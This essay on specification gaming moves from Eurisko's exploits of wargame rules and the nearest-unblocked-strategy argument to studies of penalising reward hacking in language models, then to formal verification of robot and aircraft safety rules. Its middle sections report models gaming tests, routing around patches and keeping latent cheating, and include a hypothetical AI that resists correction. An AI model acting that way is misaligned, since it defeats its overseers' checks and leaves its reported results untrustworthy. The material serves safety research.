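Some of the fleet's other advantages came from the exact wording of the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 people to 100. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so they still had enough crew after the first hit. It also included a tiny, agile ship that no ordinary enemy could hit. Since the rules allowed damaged ships to withdraw for repairs, the tiny ship could hold the front line alone while the others were repaired, and the battle could start again as often as necessary. After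 Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, the opponent surrendered without fighting.

The other entrants mostly applied principles of real warfare, so they designed the kind of fleet the organisers expected. Eurisko had only the rules to work from. *How David Beats Goliath* quotes Lenat's later remark that any finite set of rules is "a very incomplete approximation of reality".

### New rules, new gaps

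For 1982 the organisers banned repairs, which made the unhittable ship nearly useless. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, describes two more changes. Eurisko had found that fighters could get into battle without a carrier ship and then drop the extra equipment, and the organisers banned such fighters. The old rules also required every fleet to keep some fuel ships out of the fighting. Lenat's side had used warships for this, so that a fresh ship could instantly swap places with a damaged one, and the organisers slowed the exchange down.

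A draft of the changes, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), survives among Lenat's files. It contains 15 numbered proposals, including limits on ammunition and a dice roll that always hits a fighter. Another would stop designers from buying single weapons just to absorb damage, as Eurisko had done with lasers. About a third of the proposals are aimed at particular tricks like this, such as using robot pilots to get round a limit on the number of pilots. Most of the others deal with matters such as game length and unclear rules. The draft doesn't show which proposals the organisers adopted.

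According to Lenat, the modifications "introduced more new synergies (loopholes) than they eliminated". In one such loophole, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank, because staying afloat would have reduced the whole fleet's agility. Most of the ships in the winning 1982 fleet were very fast and had no armour. Johnson reports that the organisers announced the final rules only a week or so before the tournament, which left too little time for a search as long as the first. But Eurisko's general rules of thumb, such as choosing values that are nearly, but not quite, extreme, still worked. The organisers then told Lenat they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, and he did not enter again.

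*Note to Self* (2025), a wargamer's blog post, lists three national tournaments in 1981 with three different winners, so Eurisko was not the undisputed national champion. Lenat says the runner-up in his tournament had a similar but less extreme fleet, so a human player had found part of the same weakness. For decades, nobody outside Lenat's circle could inspect the program. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding the code in a Stanford archive in 2023 and says another enthusiast has since run it.

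### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, describes the general problem in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. Suppose an agent's goal makes X its best option, and the designers add a penalty they believe covers everything wrong with X. The agent may then choose the option most similar to X that the penalty doesn't cover.

Yudkowsky's example is an AI system whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people with their rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, so it switches to cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it begins work on a new drug not on the list. They penalise forcing drugs on people, and it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take them. After one more penalty, the system goes back to helping with the rubbish. It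 later becomes capable enough to resist correction and to alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

Each penalty in this story appears to work until the system can find more options. Good behaviour after a patch is therefore weak evidence that the patch prevents the harm, especially if the agent is still improving.

### What a narrow ban costs the agent

A short calculation shows why a narrow ban changes so little. Let d be the distance between an option and the agent's favourite, and suppose that the value of an option to the agent falls off as ½kd², where k sets how steeply. This is a standard approximation near the top of a smooth curve, where the slope is zero and a small step costs almost nothing. If the designers ban everything within a distance r of the favourite, the best remaining options lie on the edge of the ban, and the agent loses only

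½kr².

Take k = 2 and r = 0.1, and suppose that every option within a distance of 1 from the agent's original choice is harmful. Under the ban, the agent moves only 0.1 and loses ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.01, so its new choice is still deep inside the harmful region. It would lose ½ × 2 × 1² = 1, a hundred times as much, by moving to the nearest harmless option, and the ban gives it no reason to go that far.

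Suppose the designers respond to each new choice by adding a ban of the same size around it. If the options lie along a line, it takes 19 bans in total before the agent leaves the harmful region. If the options differ in two respects, it takes at least 100, because each ban covers a hundredth of the harmful area. With n respects, the minimum is 10ⁿ.

The size of a penalty matters as well as the width of the region it covers. An agent will accept a penalty if it would lose more by switching to an unpenalised action. In the example, any penalty above 0.01 pushes the agent out of the narrow zone, but a penalty on the whole harmful region has to exceed 1. If it is smaller, the agent keeps its original choice.

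Eurisko's fleets only partly fit the calculation. The game has thresholds, such as the one for crew numbers, rather than a smooth curve, and the 1982 fleet was in some ways the opposite of the 1981 fleet. An optimiser takes the best remaining option, which is often the nearest one but can be far away. This makes bans harder to write, because people can't find the next problem just by looking near the last one.

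### When the argument fails

The argument depends on the agent searching for high-value options. If the harmful region is a disc of radius 1 in a 100-by-100 square of options, an agent that picks at random lands in the disc about 3 times in 10,000, with or without the narrow ban. But if the disc surrounds the option that an optimiser values most, the optimiser lands in it every time. Gaps that nobody is searching for, such as most gaps in a list of commands, do much less damage.

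The argument also applies only when a ban is narrower than the harm it is meant to prevent. In noughts and crosses, a designer who wants to keep an agent out of the centre can check all nine squares and confirm that no other square is equivalent. Chess has far too many positions to check, but a program can identify a win exactly, so its designers do not have to patch its definition of good play. Yudkowsky's argument applies to settings that are too complicated to check exhaustively and have no exact definition of success.

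Eurisko once needed a ban that covered a whole class of tricks. One of its rules of thumb rose to nearly the highest possible score, and Lenat discovered that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Such tricks were hard to prevent because the rules could alter any safeguard he wrote into the code. He finally moved a small part of the program to where the rest could not modify it, so he did not have to predict how a rule might tamper with that part.

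Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that the argument was sound but might apply to few real designs. He doubted that anyone would build a system to maximise something minus an improvised penalty, because the approach "looks totally doomed". He expected reasonable designers to avoid explicit goals of this kind. Yudkowsky suspected that the alternatives would also involve maximising something.

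### Learning what the bans were for

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested that an agent could treat its bans as examples and work out what they had in common. In his illustration, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its designers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue vase, then a red one, and they add a new ban each time. After a few of these bans, the robot could infer that it should not break vases of any colour. Armstrong pointed out that even the first ban requires some learning, because the robot has to recognise a white vase in any place and any light. He hoped that, with enough varied bans, an agent might infer restrictions quite unlike any on the list, such as a ban on imprisoning children.

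One objection is that several rules can fit the same patches. A learning system that prefers simple rules should do well with the vases, since "break no vases" is simpler than a list of colours. It may do badly if people reward it by pressing a button, because "get the button pressed" also fits its experience and may be simpler than what they meant to teach. Armstrong himself worried that an agent might learn only to manipulate the person giving the patches.

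Yudkowsky doubts that people could supply enough examples. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules it describes has a very complicated shape, and he expects human values to be at least as hard to pin down. A set of labelled examples would probably leave some dimensions uncovered, and the agent could find them the next time its options expanded.

Optimisation also magnifies small errors in what the agent has learned. In the numerical example, suppose the agent infers from its patches that the harmful region has a radius of 0.9. This is close to the true value of 1, but the agent will choose an option exactly 0.9 from its favourite, which is harmful. Overestimating the radius as 1.1 would keep it safe and raise its loss only from 1 to 1.21. Yudkowsky recommends an even more cautious approach, in which the agent stays within conservative categories of approved strategies. This amounts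 to an allow list of categories.

### Trained models under penalties

Recent experiments have tested the effect of penalising *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its training score without doing the task better. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models in simulated systems of rules and patched the loopholes they found. New loopholes accumulated over 100 rounds. In the simulations of drug patents and credit cards, the models kept the same underlying exploit and adapted it to the wording of the patch. The paper attributes this to the many patches that described how an exploit looked but did not address its mechanism. Those patches are narrow bans in Yudkowsky's sense.

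Blocking some exploits can also push a model towards the others. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) blocked two of the three kinds of exploit available to a model that was already cheating, and the cheating then concentrated on the third. In another test, training with a correct reward suppressed the cheating without removing the model's ability to cheat. Eighty steps of this training cut the cheating rate to 3 per cent, but when the flawed reward came back, the rate reached 25 per cent within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps for a model starting from scratch.

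Game testers use the same effect deliberately. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), 20 separate training runs in the ice-hockey game NHL26 all settled on one of two ways to score. The paper's method masks each strategy after a run finds it, so the next run has to find a different weakness.

Other results are more favourable to patching than Christiano predicted. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models on a learned measure of quality minus a growing set of penalties. Every five training steps, a language model read a sample of outputs and could propose one new penalty, while a second model checked all outputs against the current list. In a counselling task, this produced 20 penalties over 200 steps. Rare bad habits disappeared within a few steps, but the most common ones became much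 less frequent without disappearing completely, so the list tended to grow.

Without penalties, the trained model's replies showed more than four of the listed habits on average, compared with fewer than two under the new method. Those counts exclude near variants that nobody had listed. Scores on a separate benchmark of counselling quality are better evidence. Late in training, they averaged 3.84 with penalties and 3.39 without. These results suggest that adding bans one at a time can help if something keeps writing them as fast as the model finds gaps, at least over a run of this length.

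Penalties aimed at cheating in general have produced larger reductions. *HACKTRACE* (2026) used a learned detector to penalise a coding model that otherwise cheated in 82 to 91 per cent of the runs that passed the visible tests. Strong penalties cut this share to between 1 and 5 per cent, but weak ones did not suppress the cheating. A passing run scored one point. The lower of the two strong settings deducted two points when the detector was certain of cheating, leaving a score of minus one, which is worse than failing. With a maximum penalty of half a point, a cheating run would still have scored higher than a failed one.

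*Countdown-Code* (2026) also found that the effect can spread beyond the training task. As the penalty for detected hacking increased, one model's hacking rate fell from 38 to 15 per cent on one outside programming test and from 14 to 3 per cent on another. If the model had just switched to the nearest unpenalised trick, those rates should not have fallen so far. The method requires some way to check during training whether the model has really solved the problem, which is much easier to arrange for a programming exercise than for counselling.

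## A robot with distance sensors: forbidding actions across whole ranges of readings

The bans on Eurisko's fleets were narrow because each one named a particular trick. A robot's designers can write wider bans that apply to whole ranges of sensor readings. The single rule "Never drive forward when the obstacle ahead is less than 0.2 metres away" covers infinitely many readings, including those that never came up in training. If a neural network steers the robot, the designers still have to show that the network satisfies the rule at every reading in the range.

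Corsi, Kim and Fox (June 2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, built robots with this in mind. Their robots follow instructions in ordinary language, such as "move to the red circle labelled 0", which requires a large pretrained model that can handle text and images. One version uses a model with about 256 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. No existing tool can check a rule against every input to a controller that large, so Corsi and colleagues split the robot's software in two.

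### A small network makes the final choice

The large part, called the Controller, condenses the instruction and the camera image into a context vector of 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1. The small part, called the Safety module, uses this vector and the safety sensor readings to choose the action. This module has two layers of 32 units, or about 2,000 parameters in the version with the 256-million-parameter model.

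The small module can handle safety because many hazards depend on very little information. The robot needs vision and language to work out which circle to approach, but a few distances are enough to tell whether driving forward would hit something. Since the module chooses every action, a proof about the module also covers the robot's choices.

The context vector could still lead the module to choose a bad action. Corsi and colleagues therefore require each rule to forbid the listed actions whenever the sensor readings lie in region R, whatever context vector the Controller sends. A rule that passes this check holds even if the Controller misreads the instruction or reports an object that isn't there. The vector's entries have fixed limits because the checking tool can only search a bounded range.

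### The indoor and outdoor rules

The indoor robot is a Stretch 2, a wheeled machine with a laser scanner. The module receives 11 distances, measured along rays spaced evenly from the robot's far left to its far right and capped at 3 metres. The robot can turn left, turn right or drive forward, and five rules restrict these actions.

| Rays that all read 0.2 metres or less | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|
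| 1 to 3 (left) | Turn left, drive forward |
| 4 and 5 (ahead and to the left) | Turn left, drive forward |
| 5 to 7 (ahead) | Drive forward |
| 7 and 8 (ahead and to the right) | Turn right, drive forward |
| 9 to 11 (right) | Turn right, drive forward |

Rays that a rule does not mention can take any value, so the region for the top rule is an 11-dimensional box with three sides running from 0 to 0.2 and eight from 0 to 3.

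The outdoor robot is a four-legged Unitree GO2 in a simulated square 16 metres across. Its rules use its position and heading, and apply within 2 metres of an edge. If the robot faces within 45 degrees of directly towards the edge, it must not walk forward, and if it faces within 45 degrees of directly away, it must not walk backward. Four edges and two directions of travel would need eight rules, but there are ten because headings of 179 and −179 degrees are almost the same direction yet lie at opposite ends of the scale, so two of the regions have to be split in two.

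Proving that the module obeys these rules would not show that the rules are good. Suppose the indoor robot faces a flat wall 19.5 centimetres from its scanner. Rays 5 and 7 meet the wall at a slant and read 20.5 centimetres, so no rule applies and the robot may drive forward. One step can carry it 6.3 centimetres, to about 13 centimetres from the wall. Rays 4 to 8 then all read less than 17 centimetres, and the three middle rules together forbid all three actions. The robot has obeyed every rule but has no permitted move left. Any rule that a controller checks only one step ahead has this weakness. The outdoor rules avoid this problem because they never forbid turning.

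The indoor rules can also miss thin obstacles. At 0.2 metres, neighbouring rays are about 6 centimetres apart, so a table leg 3 centimetres thick can block at most one of them. Every indoor rule requires at least two short readings, so the leg alone does not trigger any rule.

### Proving a rule with intervals

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results. A verification program can check a rule by feeding the network ranges instead of single numbers and working out the range of each sum, a method called interval propagation.

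Take a single unit that computes a score of 3x − 2y for some action, where x can be anything from 0 to 0.2 and y anything from 0.5 to 1. The score is highest when x is as large and y as small as possible:

3 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.4.

It is lowest in the opposite corner:

3 × 0 − 2 × 1 = −2.

The score therefore always lies in [−2, −0.4]. If the robot takes the action only when the score is positive, these two lines of arithmetic prove that it will not take the action for any of the infinitely many readings in this region.

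The context vector enters the sum in the same way. If the unit also adds 0.3z, where z is a context value between −1 and 1, the range widens to [−2.3, −0.1] and the rule still holds. With a weight of 0.5, the top of the range would be 0.1, and the Controller could trigger the forbidden action.

In a network with several layers, most units also replace a negative sum with zero, an operation called a ReLU. The program applies the ReLU to both ends of each range, so [−1, 3] becomes [0, 3], and passes the new ranges to the next layer. If the network picks the action with the highest score, the program can subtract one score from another and check the sign of the difference.

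The computed range always contains the true range, so a computed range that stays below zero proves that the true range does too. If the computed range crosses zero, the result is inconclusive, because the true range may be narrower and lie entirely below zero.

### Why the ranges widen, and what complete solvers add

Interval propagation does not account for different units depending on the same reading. For example, suppose a reading x lies between 0 and 1. One unit outputs x, and another outputs the larger of x − 0.5 and zero. The score is the first output minus the second, minus 0.7. When x is below 0.5, the score is x − 0.7. When x is above 0.5, the two copies of x cancel and leave −0.2. So the score never rises above −0.2.

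Interval propagation gives a range of [0, 1] for one unit and [0, 0.5] for the other, so the score's range is [−1.2, 0.3]. The score could reach 0.3 only if x were 1 in one unit and at most 0.5 in the other, which is impossible for a single reading. Each further layer combines ranges that already include such impossible pairings, so the ranges tend to widen with depth.

A *complete solver* keeps dividing the problem until it either proves the rule or finds an input that breaks it. It can divide the input range. In the example, one piece from 0 to 0.5 and four pieces of width 0.125 above it are enough, because the output range for each piece is then below zero. It can also split the problem into two cases, one where a particular ReLU passes on its sum and one where it outputs zero. Once the case is fixed for every ReLU, the network is a linear formula, and its terms can be cancelled using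 algebra.

The drawback is that the number of cases can double with every ReLU. A network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance in polynomial time. In practice, a solver can skip most of the cases, because the ranges often rule out one of a unit's two states.

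### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested their solver on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Engineers had compressed its large table of advice into 45 neural networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that no number of tests can rule out a fault between the tested points.

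They checked ten rules. Two of them state that, under certain conditions, a network never reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. The solver proved both for all 42 networks tested, in about 11 hours of computing. Another rule took more than four and a half days, and the solver still ran out of time on 4 of the 45 networks. The solver could not settle one rule, which concerned a single network.

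Two of the rules failed. One restricted the advice a network could give after "weak left" when the aircraft were far apart in height. The solver found an input where the network's advice differed from the original table. This error had also appeared in simulations, and the engineers planned to remove it by retraining. The other rule required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and slow. It failed on 35 networks, but the engineers decided that the rule was wrong, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice and the engineers considered this acceptable even when it conflicted with the rule.

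Solvers are now much faster. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three programs settled all 186 combinations of these rules and networks, each within a 116-second limit, proving 139 and finding violations in 47. A deliberately simple entry that propagated ranges without dividing the problem proved only 54 of the 139, so the other 85 proofs needed more elaborate solvers.

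The winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track. Some involved image classifiers with millions of parameters, though these problems usually covered only very small changes to one image. The program settled 38 of 60 other image-classifier problems chosen to be hard. Eight of the 13 entries, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs on a computer that rounds, so a result very close to the boundary can change.

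### A map of safe readings, made by sampling

A solver of this kind checks whether any input in a region breaks the rule. Corsi and colleagues wanted a map of where the module is safe, which is harder to compute. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) needed 234 minutes to calculate exactly how much of the input space was safe for a small network with two inputs. Their approximate method, ε-ProVe, took 0.4 seconds and found safe regions covering 78.5 per cent of the space, compared with the true figure of 79.1 per cent.

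ε-ProVe takes a box of inputs and runs the network on randomly chosen points inside it. If every point obeys the rule, it labels the box safe, and if every point breaks the rule, it labels the box unsafe. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and tries again, down to a minimum size.

The robot paper uses an extended version of this method. It calls the resulting regions "provably safe", but their guarantee is weaker than that of interval propagation. Interval propagation can fail to prove a true rule, but it cannot prove a false one, apart from rounding and software errors. Sampling can pass a box that contains a violation if no sample lands on the violation. With 3,500 samples, a box that is more than 0.5 per cent unsafe has about a 1 in 40 million chance of passing, but a box with a smaller unsafe pocket can pass easily. Corsi and colleagues therefore aim for 99.99 per cent confidence that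 no more than 0.5 per cent of the certified volume is unsafe.

How much that protects the robot depends on which inputs it encounters most often. Corsi and colleagues prove that the rate of violations in certified regions is at most the product of the unsafe share, the certified volume and the robot's highest density of visits to any one point in the input space. For the indoor robot, with 78.9 per cent certified, the limit is about 0.4 per cent of steps if its visits are spread evenly over all possible inputs. If it spends all its time in one hundredth of them, the limit rises to 39 per cent.

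### What happened to the readings that failed

In every task, some of the trained module's inputs remained uncertified. Corsi and colleagues covered these inputs with a shield rather than retraining the module until the rules held everywhere, although they suggest using the violations for further training. The shield replaces any choice that breaks a rule. Inside the certified regions, the module acts without a check.

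| Simulated task | Certified volume | Computing time | Success without / with shield | Violations without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple square arena | 99.4% | 23 seconds | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Indoor, custom Controller | 78.9% | 25 minutes | 73.1% / 71.3% | 1.3% / 0% |
| Indoor, pretrained robot model | 91.2% | 45 minutes | 80.1% / 68.2% | 2.7% / 0% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 55 minutes | 89.6% / 87.2% | 1.6% / 0% |

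The shield removed every observed violation. If each average covers 300 runs (100 for each of three random seeds), the true violation rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. Task success fell by about 2 percentage points in two of the tasks but by 12 points for the robot with the pretrained model, even though the shield replaced only 1.13 per cent of that robot's actions. An indoor run can last 500 steps, so the shield may still replace five or six actions in one run.

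The certified volume did not predict this loss of success. The indoor robot with the larger certified volume lost more, and its shield intervened about nine times as often. Volume counts every combination of 11 distances equally, including many that no real room would produce.

The five indoor rules take only a few comparisons to check, so the shield could check every action instead of only some. It would then enforce the rules without the 0.5 per cent allowance. Corsi and colleagues argue that checking can be slow when a robot has a continuous range of actions and many constraints, but that matters little for these five rules. For a robot this simple, the certificate is mainly useful before deployment, because it shows the designers where the module already behaves well without the shield.

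Corsi and colleagues also tested a version of the indoor software, without retraining, on a real Stretch 2 in an area of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres. In 18 runs with the shield on, the robot never collided and reached its goal 61.1 per cent of the time. With the shield off, it reached its goal equally often but collided in 27.8 per cent of runs. If both tests had 18 runs, chance alone would produce a difference in collisions this large slightly less than one time in 20.

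The certificate for the real robot was much weaker, because the verifier used only 100 samples per box. Corsi and colleagues report 97.6 per cent confidence that no more than 0.5 per cent is unsafe. Under the formula in Marzari and colleagues, however, 100 samples give about 39 per cent confidence in that limit for a single box. At 97.6 per cent confidence, the limit would be about 3.7 per cent.

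### Hazards that no sensor measures

Rules like these can only express a hazard that some sensor measures directly. A laser scanner measures distance, so "closer than 0.2 metres" is a range of readings. The readings do not show whether the obstacle is a curtain or a child, so the robot has to keep the same distance from both. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of a glass cup, which a robot should not put down near the edge of a table. A rule based on 11 distance readings cannot distinguish a cup from any other object.

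A camera supplies more information, but nobody has a formula over pixels that defines "pedestrian". The same person produces completely different pixel values in sunlight and at dusk, or from the front and from behind. "About to spill" is even harder to define because it depends on things the image may not show, such as how firmly the gripper holds the cup. The survey *Physical AI* notes that an image can be evidence of an object's shape while leaving its mass, friction and contact with other things uncertain. In its example of a robot washing a cup, even perfect movements do not establish that the cup is clean, since "cleanliness needs its own observable criterion".

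Verification programs can work on images, but their rules usually start from a particular picture. In a typical competition problem, the program checks whether the network would keep a photograph's label if every pixel changed by up to 1/255 of its range. This covers an enormous number of images, but to a person they all look like the original. A thousand such proofs amount to a list of a thousand photographs, each with its near-identical variants, and none of the proofs would cover a picture of a pedestrian in a new pose.

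One of the competition's problem sets avoids this problem by using a second network to draw road scenes. This network takes the distance to the car in front and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces an image. A solver can then check whether another network estimates the distance correctly from these images across a whole range of distances and surroundings. Ladner and colleagues report that the best programs settled 20 of these 21 problems. The region is again a range of physical quantities, but the proof applies only to images that the drawing network can produce, and no formula shows that these include every real view of a car. The other option is to use a classifier instead of a written definition of the region.

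The best reply to the objection is that a narrow guarantee is still useful if it does not depend on the large model. The Controller may misunderstand the instruction or lose track of where the robot is, but a rule proved for every context vector still holds. In the tests on the real robot, the position tracker gave the software a wrong location, but the robot still avoided obstacles because the laser scanner was unaffected.

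That independence only helps if the laser readings are right. The rules apply to readings rather than obstacles, and the real robot's software processes the readings before the module receives them. When a ray returns no valid measurement, the software enters 3 metres, the same value as for open space, so an object that returned no laser light would look like a clear path. Entering zero instead would be more cautious, but the robot would then stop for obstacles that do not exist. The software also averages each ray over the last three to five scans, taken at about ten a second. If someone steps into a clear path in front of the robot, up to about half a second can pass before the average falls below 0.2 metres.

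## Aircraft collision avoidance: a formula in place of half a trillion cases

The indoor robot's rules covered only its next step, so the robot could obey them all and still end up with no permitted move. Two aircraft flying towards each other need a rule that covers the rest of the encounter. Researchers worked out such rules for ACAS X, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed to warn pilots about nearby aircraft and tell them how to avoid a collision.

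The FAA intended ACAS X to succeed TCAS, a system it began to develop in the 1970s after a series of mid-air collisions. ACAS X gives pilots instructions for climbing or descending, but never for turning. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) lists 16 of these instructions, called advisories. Eight limit the rate of climb or descent to 0, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 feet per minute. Two require the pilot to maintain at least the current rate, and two require a climb or descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. The other four strengthen an earlier advisory, to 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute. When the pilot does not need to act, the system outputs "clear of conflict".

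The aim is to prevent near mid-air collisions. One occurs when another aircraft, the *intruder*, is within 500 feet (about 150 metres) horizontally and within 100 feet (30 metres) above or below at the same moment. The failure set therefore contains every state in which the intruder is inside the flat cylinder that these distances define around the pilot's own aircraft.

### The score table

ACAS X chooses its advisories from a table of scores that a computer calculated in advance. The designers modelled an encounter as a *Markov decision process*, which gives the probabilities of what happens after each action. They attached a large penalty to a near mid-air collision and a small one to each advisory, because pilots may start to ignore a system that interrupts them too often. The table scores every advisory in every listed state by its expected total penalty. In flight, ACAS X estimates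 the current state, interpolates between the nearest entries and picks the advisory with the best score, with some adjustments for factors such as height above the ground.

The core of this table divides a five-dimensional space into 29,212,664 regions for interpolation. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) put the resulting number of cases at half a trillion or more in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*. Run 13, the version that Jeannin and colleagues examined, lists 45 relative heights, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 33 states of the previous advisory, 101 horizontal distances, 187 closing speeds and 37 angles of approach, which gives 648,591,384,375 combinations.

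Simulating one encounter from each combination would leave gaps between the entries, as the car's list did, and the pilot can respond to each advisory in infinitely many ways. Jeannin and colleagues therefore set the table aside and derived a formula for the region in which each advisory is safe. They proved the formula correct, then used it to check the table.

### Deriving the safe region

For an advisory to climb, let r be the horizontal distance between the aircraft, s the speed at which that distance shrinks, and h the intruder's height above the pilot's aircraft (negative if the intruder is lower). The pilot's aircraft has vertical speed v, and the advisory requires at least u. The derivation assumes that the aircraft approach head-on and that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. If the intruder is climbing or descending, v and u are measured relative to its vertical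 speed.

The pilot can comply by accelerating harder or climbing faster than the advisory requires. The least compliant response is to accelerate at the minimum rate a that ACAS X assumes, usually a quarter of gravity (g/4), and to stop accelerating on reaching u. After t seconds, this response has raised the aircraft by

G(t) = vt + ½at² before it reaches u, and

G(t) = ut − (u − v)²/(2a) afterwards.

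The last term is the height lost because the aircraft cannot reach u instantly. Every other compliant response keeps the aircraft at or above this path.

Now suppose that the cylinder moves along the path with the aircraft. The intruder stays outside the cylinder if, at every time t,

|r − st| > 500 or h < G(t) − 100.

An intruder that passes below the cylinder on the lowest path also passes below it on every higher path, so checking this one path covers all compliant responses. The region leaves out intruders that would pass above, because the pilot could climb into them while still complying with the advisory.

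The words "at every time t" are still a problem, since a computer cannot check infinitely many moments one by one. Logicians call such a phrase a *quantifier*, and the next step is to find an equivalent formula without one. Suppose the intruder is more than 500 feet away and the pilot's aircraft is not descending. The intruder comes within horizontal range after

T = (r − 500)/s

seconds. From then on the pilot's aircraft only gains height, so T is the most dangerous moment, and the whole condition reduces to

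h < G(T) − 100.

The worst moment differs in other situations. If the aircraft is descending when the advisory arrives, it may reach its lowest point while the intruder is within range, and the formula has to use that point. If the advisory permits a slow descent, the worst moment comes as the intruder leaves the range. The full formula has six cases, and a mirrored version covers advisories to descend.

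Encounters that are not head-on need only one change to the formula. Suppose the intruder's path relative to the pilot's aircraft would pass 300 feet to one side. It crosses a narrower part of the cylinder, so √(500² − 300²) = 400 feet replaces 500. If the path passes more than 500 feet to the side, the two aircraft cannot have a near collision at any height.

### One encounter worked through

Two aircraft are flying level at the same height, so h and v are both zero. They are closing at 800 feet per second (about 880 km/h), and ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. To gain 100 feet, the aircraft first accelerates upward at g/4, about 8 feet per second squared. It reaches the required climb rate after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet, and climbs the other 61 feet in 2.4 seconds at a steady 25 feet per second. The full 100 feet takes about 5.6 seconds.

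In that time the distance between the aircraft shrinks by about 4,440 feet. Adding the cylinder's radius of 500 feet gives 4,940, so the climb has to begin when the intruder is at least about 4,950 feet away. ACAS X allows the pilot up to 5 seconds to react to an ordinary advisory. If the aircraft stays level during the delay, the distance shrinks by another 4,000 feet, so ACAS X has to issue the advisory when the intruder is about 8,950 feet away.

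The version that Jeannin and colleagues proved for delayed responses requires more room than this, because it allows for the pilot accelerating in the wrong direction during the delay. Suppose the pilot accelerates downwards at g/3 for the full 5 seconds. The aircraft is then 134 feet lower and descending at 54 feet per second. It needs almost 25 more seconds to stop descending and climb to 100 feet above the intruder. The required distance grows to about 24,300 feet, or four nautical miles. Few pilots would react like this, so the formula rejects many advisories that would work in practice.

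### What the theorem states

Jeannin and colleagues wrote their model in *differential dynamic logic*, a formal language for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, give the theorem in this condensed form:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

"init" stands for simple conditions, such as the acceleration a being positive, and L means that the current state is in the safe region of the current advisory. The square brackets mean "after every possible run of" the program inside them. The program is a loop, and the star means that it can repeat any number of times. In each round, the system either chooses a new advisory, which must pass the test ?L, or keeps the old one. The pilot then picks any acceleration that complies, and both aircraft move for any length of time. According to the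 theorem, if the encounter starts in the safe region, no run ever brings the intruder into the cylinder.

The proof uses the region as a *loop invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and still holds after every round. If the intruder is clear of the cylinder along the whole lowest path, it is also clear along the rest of that path a second later. A pilot who climbs harder than necessary only widens the gap. Changing the advisory cannot break the invariant either, because the system may choose only an advisory that satisfies it. As long as the assumptions hold, checking the present state therefore guarantees safety at every later moment, and the region contains no doomed states. The program KeYmaera X checked each step of the proof.

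The theorem uses symbols where a particular version of ACAS X has numbers. If the FAA changes the size of the cylinder or the assumed acceleration, engineers can substitute the new value and keep the proof. For instance, ACAS X assumes that pilots accelerate at g/3 in response to a strengthened advisory. Using g/3 in the worked encounter reduces the distance at which the climb must begin from about 4,940 feet to 4,630. The proof also covers any new advisory that consists of a direction and a rate, as the 16 existing ones do. In a table of separately checked cases, a change to one of these numbers could alter any entry, so all of them would need to be checked again.

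### Checking the real table

To test the table, the researchers looked up the advisory for each listed state and checked whether the state lay in that advisory's region. They counted a failure, or *counterexample*, only if another available advisory would have passed. They treated "clear of conflict" as safe if some advisory would still be safe after one more second of free flight.

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) ran this comparison for pilots who respond at once and pilots who take 3 seconds. The 2016 study varied the delay and the pilot's acceleration, and added a test that allows ACAS X to correct its first advisory later.

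| Comparison | States checked | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, immediate response | 648.6 billion | 15.6 billion (2.4%) |
| 2015, 3-second delay | 648.6 billion | 15.2 billion (2.3%) |
| 2016, one advisory followed forever | About 196 billion | 14.8 to 15.5 billion (about 8%) |
| 2016, later corrections allowed | 648.6 billion | 32 to 899 million (0.005% to 0.14%) |

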